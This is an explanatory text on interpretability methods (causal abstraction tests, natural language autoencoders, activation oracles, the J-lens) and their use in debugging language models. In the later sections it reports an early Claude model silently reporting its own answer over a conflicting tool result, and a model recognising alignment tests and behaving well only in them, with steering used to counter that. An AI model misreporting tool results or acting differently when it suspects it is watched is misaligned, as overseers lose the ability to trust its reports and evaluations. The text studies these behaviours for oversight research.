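A small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, shows how this differs from ordinary accuracy. Their network has to output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two units compute

- u₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
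- u₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the network outputs "true" if u₁ + u₂ is more than 1. It is right for all four possible inputs. The obvious account is that each unit holds one input. To test this, take the base input (1, 0) and copy u₂ from the source input (0, 1). On the obvious account both inputs now count as true, so the output should be "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the network outputs "false". Each unit also carries a little of the other input, which the account leaves out.

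The IIA for this network is 81.25%, or 26 trials out of 32. Units with no effect on the output would have scored 75%, because the account predicts no change in three quarters of the trials. The network's score is only 6.25 percentage points higher.

A defender of the account could object that the test was unfair, because no input ever gives the network the values 0.45 and 0.5 together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem and divides departures from a network's normal states into harmless and pernicious ones. How much the objection matters depends on what the account is for. Someone who only wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs can reasonably ignore a state that no input produces, but a developer who intends to edit one of the units can't, because the edit may create such a state.

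### When the map does the work

Networks seldom keep each value in its own group of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to handle this. The method learns an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. In the original version, the map is a rotation, so a new coordinate can combine the activations of many neurons. Researchers swap some of the new coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

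A simpler account can get a perfect score even when the network uses a different mechanism. In one experiment, the method found what looked like a representation of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But the researchers could break it down into representations of the identity of each word.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

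- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would output, and select an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to be able to produce each answer from some activation.

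Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A small untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of more than 80% with the most complex map. The other task was to choose between two names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Complex maps reached 100% IIA on language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training.

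The test becomes somewhat informative again when the map is restricted to linear functions, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. With linear maps, the largest model's IIA rose roughly in step with its accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues still hesitate to recommend linear maps in general, partly because the IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map was learning some of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, but small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

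The other safeguard is to test the map on new material. The complex map's accuracy was low on test sentences containing names that were not in its training data. A map that had located a real step in the computation should have stayed accurate when the names changed. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case which maps to allow, so a high IIA means little unless the researchers also report how complex the map was and which new inputs they tested it on.

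### Simple maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear alignment maps can also give misleading results. It begins with a thought experiment in which a neuron is added to a language model that correctly matches "key" with "is" and "keys" with "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the same layer, some direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can choose a coordinate that runs diagonally between the neuron and that direction. Swapping this coordinate between two runs lets a difference in gender change the verb, so the test wrongly suggests that the model makes verbs plural after female subjects.

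The researchers found the same effect in real models. For example, they tested the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by storing whether to carry a one. Adding 27 and 64 to get 91 requires a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Copying the stored value from the second sum to the first should therefore change 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find a variable that behaved like this using rotations alone, but they found one using a slightly more flexible linear map and only two dimensions of the activations. When they removed those two dimensions, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions made no difference.

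This is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add, but the researchers acknowledge that other parts might have compensated for the loss, so they also looked at the geometry. For real agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the direction that changes the output. In the false cases, the two were at right angles, so the map had joined two unrelated things.

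### More than one account can pass

More than one account might pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count the possible accounts in networks small enough to check nearly everything. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

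Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parts. Méloux and colleagues admit that their toy networks may be a poor guide to language models, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale to show why.

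Whether this matters depends on the decision. A developer who wants to correct an error may accept any account that predicts the correction's effects. An auditor who wants to say that a model does not use an applicant's birthplace has a harder task, because another account that passes the same tests might include birthplace.

Some of the competing accounts may be the same account in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their method can compare two models without anyone having to describe what either of them does:

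1. Make variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Measure how similar the internal activations of a model are to those of its own variant, and to those of the other model.
3. Repeat with many variants. If a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, the two probably share an interpretation.

The score runs from 0, when a model's own variant is always the closer match, to 1, when it is closer only half the time. Sun and Toneva calibrated it on 600 small transformers built around six known algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Pairs of models that used the same algorithm scored high, pairs that used different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01.

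On the task of choosing between two names, models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged scores of 0.92 and 0.73 with other models in their own family, but only 0.13 with models in the other family. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the method proves reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But they would still have to know which parts don't matter before making the variants, and a high score doesn't show that a description of the shared algorithm is right.

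### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

Philosophers raised a version of the triviality problem long before Sutter and colleagues proved their theorem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a program whenever some mapping connects their states, the condition for implementation is far too easy to meet. The usual reply was to require the mapping to preserve causal relations as well as states. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping can take any form.

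Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless defend causal abstraction as the basis of computational explanation. In their view, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and what would happen if things were otherwise. A computational explanation does this with an algorithm, so the algorithm's causes and effects must match the system's. Causal abstraction precisely defines this match. They allow researchers to redescribe the system's variables before looking for the match, because trained networks spread information across many units.

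The most instructive example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of items. It checks whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four items in one step. It never checks the second pair by itself. But someone who knows the final answer and whether the first pair matches can infer whether the second pair does. So, under a suitable redescription, the circuit counts as implementing the simpler algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results.

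Many people would deny that the circuit really works that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it implements the algorithm, and even that networks implement every algorithm the theorem covers, but they argue that some of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in untested cases. For example, if we explain a child's success with shapes and faces by saying that the child compares each pair, we should expect the child to manage arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was too general, however well it fitted the earlier trials. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite 2025 work by Huang and others, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

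This division is sensible, but it gives up the connection to the system's parts, which matters for *mechanistic* explanation. An algorithm can describe how to control a system without describing its parts. In the circuit with two pairs, for example, no part holds the result for the second pair, so a developer has nothing to locate or repair. Appealing to new cases also leaves open which ones count. A loan explanation that holds for next month's applicants may fail after a recession, and no theory of abstraction can determine how far ahead the bank should look.

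### Checks before passing on the simpler account

Anyone can run the following checks before giving a simplified account to a developer, an auditor or an end user. The checks test the account as a hypothesis about particular parts of the network, so an account that names no parts fails without being tested.

1. Write down at least one rival account, and choose base and source inputs for which the two predict different outputs.
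2. Work out what IIA units with no effect would score, and report it beside the real result.
3. Ablate the parts alone and together, with more than one replacement value. Compare the damage with that from random parts of the same size and from another task's circuit.
4. Use the simplest alignment map that works. Fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If that scores as well, the result says nothing about what the network has learned.
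5. Test the map on names, wordings and situations that played no part in fitting it.
6. Remove the dimensions that the map found. If the behaviour survives, look for backups, and check whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output.
7. Repeat the interchange interventions with the final wording of the account. If the bank tells an applicant that the network "compares income with debts", copying the supposed result of that comparison from another application should change the risk score as the sentence implies.
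8. Tell the recipient which kinds of input the tests covered and how often the account failed on them.

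## Turning internal states into readable text

An explanation of a network can pass all these checks and still mean nothing to the person who asked for it. Suppose the bank's auditor receives a correct list of the 40 features that raised an applicant's risk score, each with only a number and a strength. Nobody could tell from "feature 2,047, strength 3.1" whether birthplace had anything to do with it. The circuit that chooses between Mary and John would be just as opaque if it were presented as a bare list of 26 heads. Readers can follow it because Wang and colleagues gave the groups of heads names such as "name movers".

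People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. They first used these models to label single neurons and features, and then to answer questions about a whole activation. Now they train models to describe an activation unprompted. The output has become easier to read but harder to connect with particular parts of the network.

### From labels to answers

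Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace automatic labelling to OpenAI's 2023 project on the neurons of GPT-2. Researchers later applied the method to the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model writes a label for each neuron or feature, and researchers judge the label by how well it predicts activity on further text. As the OpenAI researchers pointed out, this test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that tends to accompany it. For example, a neuron labelled "foreign birthplace" might respond to certain postcodes instead, and the label would seem accurate until immigrants began to settle elsewhere.

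Labels also cover one part at a time, so the reader still has to work out what dozens of active features mean together. A language model can instead read the whole activation. Researchers first tried this with models that had not been trained for the task, by inserting an activation into a model's prompt as if it were a word. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained models to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA.

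Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended that training to a wider range of tasks. The prompt for an activation oracle contains a placeholder for each activation and a question, such as whether the text was positive. Early in the oracle's processing, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length:

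h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some, the researchers know the answer because they know the hidden instructions behind a conversation. Others are yes-or-no classifications. In the rest, the oracle has to produce the words just before or after the position in the text that the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Although the oracles had never encountered activations from such models, they named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They were often wrong, and they sounded just as confident when guessing because they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

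*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding words from the activation and answers from those. A correct answer produced this way reveals no more than the transcript would. One way to exclude text inversion is to train a model on facts about fictional people and give it a prompt that contains only a name. When asked about the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were right about 14% of the time on open models, against 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. They therefore recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, but not much of it.

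### How a natural language autoencoder works

Questions can also suggest their own answers. An oracle asked whether a model takes the user for a Russian speaker may say yes simply because the question mentions Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic released in May 2026, compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed form is a few short passages of English. It uses three copies of one language model:

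- The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
- The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation.

Training tries to make the rebuilt activation ĥ match the original h:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

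FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always produced the mean, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose a layer has two neurons and we test the NLA on two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.3) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

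Plain copies of the target model can't do this task. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. However, the verbaliser's initial training data consisted of one model's guesses about another, which the researchers admit introduces unknown biases.

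The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. The descriptions that give the closest matches to the original receive the highest rewards, so the verbaliser becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reconstructor learns from the same examples by ordinary regression. For three Claude models, this stage raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

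Nothing in the loss requires the description to be in English, or to mean anything. Two models that train together could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start the text became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In simplified form,

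reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL

where KL compares the verbaliser's current probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty holds the verbaliser to its original style. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 0.01.

Text that looks normal could still contain a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

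### Changing a rhyme by editing the text

The best-known NLA experiment returns to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Researchers had already found features for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the second line began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit again and again. They then did the following:

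1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and subtracted one from the other.
3. They added this difference, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's real activation at the line break, and let the model finish the poem.

This worked in about half of the trials. One couplet now ended "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other endings were less coherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

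The experiment shows that the edited words correspond to a direction in the activations that influences the rhyme. The researchers would not have found such a direction using a description unconnected to the model's processing. But the experiment doesn't confirm the rest of the description, which also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt. Because the researchers changed all three words together, they can't tell how much each one contributed.

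It is also unclear whether the first experiment altered a plan or just made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, and odd answers became much more common. Since the edit didn't insert the desired answer, the effect can't come from making a word more likely. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but not that it must be a belief about rewards. The added direction might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

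A stricter version of the poem experiment failed. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding a difference, and Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning. An NLA reads a single layer at a single word, so it can describe a plan there even if the activation that matters most is somewhere else.

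### Which statements to trust

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates confabulation with a line that the NLA invented for the poem, "Wearing my white jacket". To measure the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the NLA's descriptions into claims and check each one against the text the target model was reading.

Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA identified the subject but named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. As a working rule, the researchers therefore read for themes and give weight to a specific claim only if it recurs across neighbouring words.

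The rule is sensible, but all the evidence for it comes from claims about the text. Descriptions implying that the model suspects a test cannot be checked against a transcript. Recurrence is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbaliser describes very similar activations each time and may make the same mistake about all of them.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reward should favour true ones. When the researchers deleted claims from a description, removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. A likely reason the rate didn't fall is that a false claim can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king points it towards Korean history almost as well as the name of the right one.

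*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NLAs were retrained on three open models, confabulation and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76–93% of the assertions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. But a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A description can therefore carry a lot of information even when nearly every sentence is unreliable, which is awkward for human readers because they take in sentences one by one.

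Lek and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so a reconstructor that must output a single estimate does no better than it would without the description. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and is trained to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, "horizontal" rules out up, and the verbaliser is rewarded. The share of assertions that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78–84% in their standard NLAs to 61–73% in Flow-NLA, which is still a majority.

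Rewarding accuracy directly can make a verbaliser's descriptions vague. Bazzani and Mossing had another model judge the verbaliser's claims and adjust the reward. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vaguer. For example, a description that had named a Korean club at a particular university became an "academic event or presentation announcement". The university was wrong, so the vaguer text was more accurate but less informative. Using the judge only for a short final phase of training made the claims more accurate without much of this vagueness.

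They also found that a higher FVE doesn't always make the text more useful. Early in training, the descriptions got better at revealing when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Later they got worse at both, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### The J-lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The J-lens produces a ranked list of words rather than sentences, showing which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

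The method starts from a small change to an activation in some layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations, both at the same word and at later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how strongly each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers average these tables over word positions and a thousand prompts:

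J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging matters because a table from one prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it is making of the idea in that prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, a table W that gives every word in its vocabulary a score:

word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a couplet that was going to end in "coming fight", swapping "fight" for "light" produced "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps gave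 the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the states that can be made by combining a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In one test, they found a direction for each unspoken middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part.

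The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes consciously accessible when it is available to many processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to the human case. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. The J-lens can be useful whether or not they do. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outsider, treats the J-lens and the J-space as separate.

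Unlike an NLA, the J-lens has no intermediate language model that could make up a quotation. But it covers only ideas that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also lists words without showing how they are related, so "spider" and "legs" could come from a question about anatomy or a description of a nightmare.

A word can also appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the first two answers, the second from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

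### Is the text a mechanistic explanation?

An NLA's description of the poem isn't a mechanistic explanation by the definitions that philosophers use. It gives the content of one activation but doesn't identify the heads or neurons that produced that activation, or the later ones that use it. Similarly, a chemical analysis of the gap between two nerve cells can identify the molecules there without showing which cell released them or what they do to the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves call the verbaliser a black box and "non-mechanistic". It can't show which part of an activation led to which statement, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge much the same about activation oracles.

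Šekrst and Geld go further and doubt that the training favours explanations of any kind. The reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation it should rebuild. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first hints at why the model represents Texas when someone asks for the capital. If both phrases led to equally good reconstructions, training would not push the verbaliser towards the one that explains more. In practice their scores would probably differ a little, but the difference would depend on how closely the reconstruction matched the activation, not on how well the phrase explained it.

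In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help predict a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When they were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or sparse autoencoder features than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that altered the behaviour. The predictor wasn't allowed to intervene on the model it was studying, so this is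 evidence against relying on the text alone, but not against using it to choose an experiment.

Anthropic also mostly uses NLAs to choose experiments when it debugs and audits its own models. Suppose the bank's loan network were a language model, and an NLA's descriptions kept mentioning a foreign birthplace as the model read an application. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that birthplace affects the score, and would know which words to look at. The auditor would still need an interchange intervention to confirm it, and would have to trace the heads and neurons that carried the information to find out how it reached the score.

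## Developers: finding the cause of an error and correcting it

An auditor who confirms that birthplace affects the bank's risk scores can report it, but a developer still has to remove the effect without damaging the rest of the network. The cause may also lie outside the network, in its training data or the software around it, so examining the internal states often only helps the developer decide where else to look.

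Investigations differ in their order, but a complete one includes these steps:

1. Reproduce the fault and record how often it occurs.
2. Read the model's internal states before and during the fault.
3. Form a hypothesis that predicts something not yet observed.
4. Test it by changing the prompt or the activations.
5. Trace the cause to the training data, the training method or the surrounding software.
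6. Correct it there if possible.
7. Repeat the original test, and check that other abilities have survived.

The count in the first step matters because many faults are intermittent. Suppose a model gives a faulty answer 2% of the time, and a developer tries a correction that does nothing at all. The chance that the next n answers contain no fault is

0.98ⁿ

For 50 answers, this chance is about 36%, so finding no errors in them is weak evidence that the correction worked. The chance falls below 5% at about 150 answers. A developer who never measured the original error rate can't tell how many answers to check.

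### Russian answers to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the user had written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this during Anthropic's pre-release checks using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into an English description.

In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian at points before that word, and a later word can't affect an earlier activation because this kind of language model processes text from left to right. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

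The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. To see whether this went beyond one conversation, the researchers searched for language names in the descriptions from five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language the model later switched to appeared persistently and well before the switch, while other foreign languages were almost never mentioned. If the NLA merely tended to invent foreign languages, it would have mentioned the wrong ones too.

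This is good evidence that the descriptions corresponded to something in the model. But the model switched languages in all five conversations, so they can't show how often it makes the same guess about a user and still answers in English.

The researchers then asked what kind of training would teach a model to guess people's first languages. They suspected faulty prompt-response pairs in the fine-tuning data, where the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model trained on such a pair has to produce, say, a Russian response to an English prompt. It can only predict the Russian from small traces of the original in the English text, such as a place name or an oddly translated phrase. After enough of these pairs, it may find such traces in messages from people who have only ever spoken English. The researchers later found training data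 that matched their description.

The search could easily have failed, which makes its success more convincing. But a match alone doesn't show that those pairs caused all of the switching. Developers can test this directly by training a comparable model with the faulty pairs removed, or with their responses translated, and counting how often it changes language. If the switching stops, the same change to the training data also corrects the error.

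The NLA led the researchers to the right data, but they may not have needed it to find the cause. A developer who sees English prompts with Russian answers might simply search the training data for the same mismatch with an ordinary language-identification program, and the case doesn't show that a simpler method like this would have missed it. Internal readings are likely to be more valuable when the fault looks nothing like the data that caused it.

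### An answer that ignored the tool

Anthropic's automated tests also found a fault that looked more like dishonesty. Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned if the result was wrong or surprising. In one example, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The testers had instructed it to report results accurately and told it that users couldn't see its tools' output.

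The model might have worked out 491 before it called the tool and then reused that answer, or it might have read 492 and set out to hide it. The NLA's descriptions pointed to the first possibility. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the misreported answer, not at the words before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered, rather than planning to deceive.

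Because NLA explanations contain made-up details, the researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each learned feature contributed to a particular answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was still processing the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's result. When the model produced its final answer, attention carried over information from both the early calculation and the tool's result, but the early calculation had more influence.

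The graph is better evidence of where the number came from than of why the model said nothing. An NLA reads only one layer, so it could miss a plan that another layer represents. A developer also needs to test the graph's estimates directly, by suppressing the "91" features and checking whether the model then reports 492.

Suppressing them would be a poor correction, though, because 491 was the right answer. The user should have been given both numbers and told that they disagreed. Further training on responses that point out a tool's mistakes is more promising. If the evidence had favoured a plan to deceive, the developer would instead need to find out what in training had rewarded the deception.

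### Where the useful answers were

The useful explanation of the language fault was a fact about the training data, which isn't part of the network at any level. In Craver and Bechtel's distinction between composition and causation, neurons and attention heads make up the mechanism that produces the Russian answer, while the faulty pairs are a cause of the network having that mechanism. Explanations of how the network works and of how it came to work that way can both be true, and which one the developer needs depends on the decision they have to make.

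Internal evidence still helped to find the cause, but at a high level of abstraction. The explanation "The model represents this user as a Russian speaker" was specific enough to count against the vodka as the cause and to suggest what kind of data to look for, even though it doesn't identify a single head or neuron. A complete circuit diagram would probably have led to the same correction.

The tool case needed more detail because the researchers had to find out which of two sources had supplied the number. To do so, they distinguished features that were active at different points in the text and compared their influence on the answer. Rabiza's advice to give developers the lower levels therefore fits this case better than the other. Developers often can't know at the start how much detail they will need, so it makes sense to begin with a coarse reading that takes little effort and look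 more closely only if it leaves two explanations that call for different corrections.

### Four ways to change a model

Once developers know what is wrong, they can change the prompt, the weights or the activations. The table shows how the main methods apply to the language fault.

| Method | What it changes | Possible correction | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | Tell the model to answer in the language of the user's message | Whether it still makes false assumptions about the user |
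| Further training | Many weights, through examples | Train on pairs whose prompt and response are in the same language | Whether unrelated behaviour has changed |
| Steering | Activations, while the model runs | Subtract a direction for "this user speaks Russian" | Whether it still serves people who do speak Russian |
| Weight editing | Selected weights, permanently | Weaken the connections that turn the guess into a Russian answer | Whether it can still translate into Russian |

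Prompting is the correction that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to undo. It often beat interpretability methods on AxBench, the 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues. In a steering task, the developer already knows which concept to promote and can ask for it in a prompt. AxBench therefore gives developers a reason to try prompting before steering, but it is weak evidence about whether interpretability helps them find the unknown cause of an error.

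Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reports the same division from his work at Google DeepMind. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. They could detect a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or change it with a steering vector, a direction added to or subtracted from the activations.

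Steering earns its place where a prompt would defeat itself. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Telling it that this was not a test would probably have made it more suspicious. Anthropic's researchers instead compared its activations on two kinds of prompt and subtracted the difference:

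v = activation for "you're in a test" − activation for "you are talking to a real user"

new activation = old activation − αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. According to Smith and colleagues, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases with this change. The steering repaired the test Anthropic needed before it could judge any correction, but did not itself correct the model. A result like this also needs a control, because disturbing a model's activations might itself make the model behave badly. One option is to subtract random directions of the same length and see whether the rate of misaligned behaviour rises as much.

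Developers usually make lasting changes through further training, but Orgad and colleagues warn that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may have unexpected results. Better data can reduce the cost. Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabelled examples. In 2025 Agia and colleagues used them to identify harmful demonstrations in robot training data, and achieved the best results so far with 33% of the original data. For the language fault, developers might have used such a method to trace the Russian answers to the faulty pairs without describing the model's internal states.

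Weight editing could be the most precise way to correct an error. A developer would find the components responsible and alter only those, which might allow a released model to be corrected quickly and cheaply. Orgad and colleagues consider this one of the most useful things interpretability could offer, but not yet fully practical. Even finding the right components isn't always enough, as the earlier work on factual recall showed.

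### Neurons as ready-made tools

Probes and steering vectors usually require labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders have to learn a dictionary of features first. A developer facing a new fault may have neither. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing neurons could be used instead, without further training.

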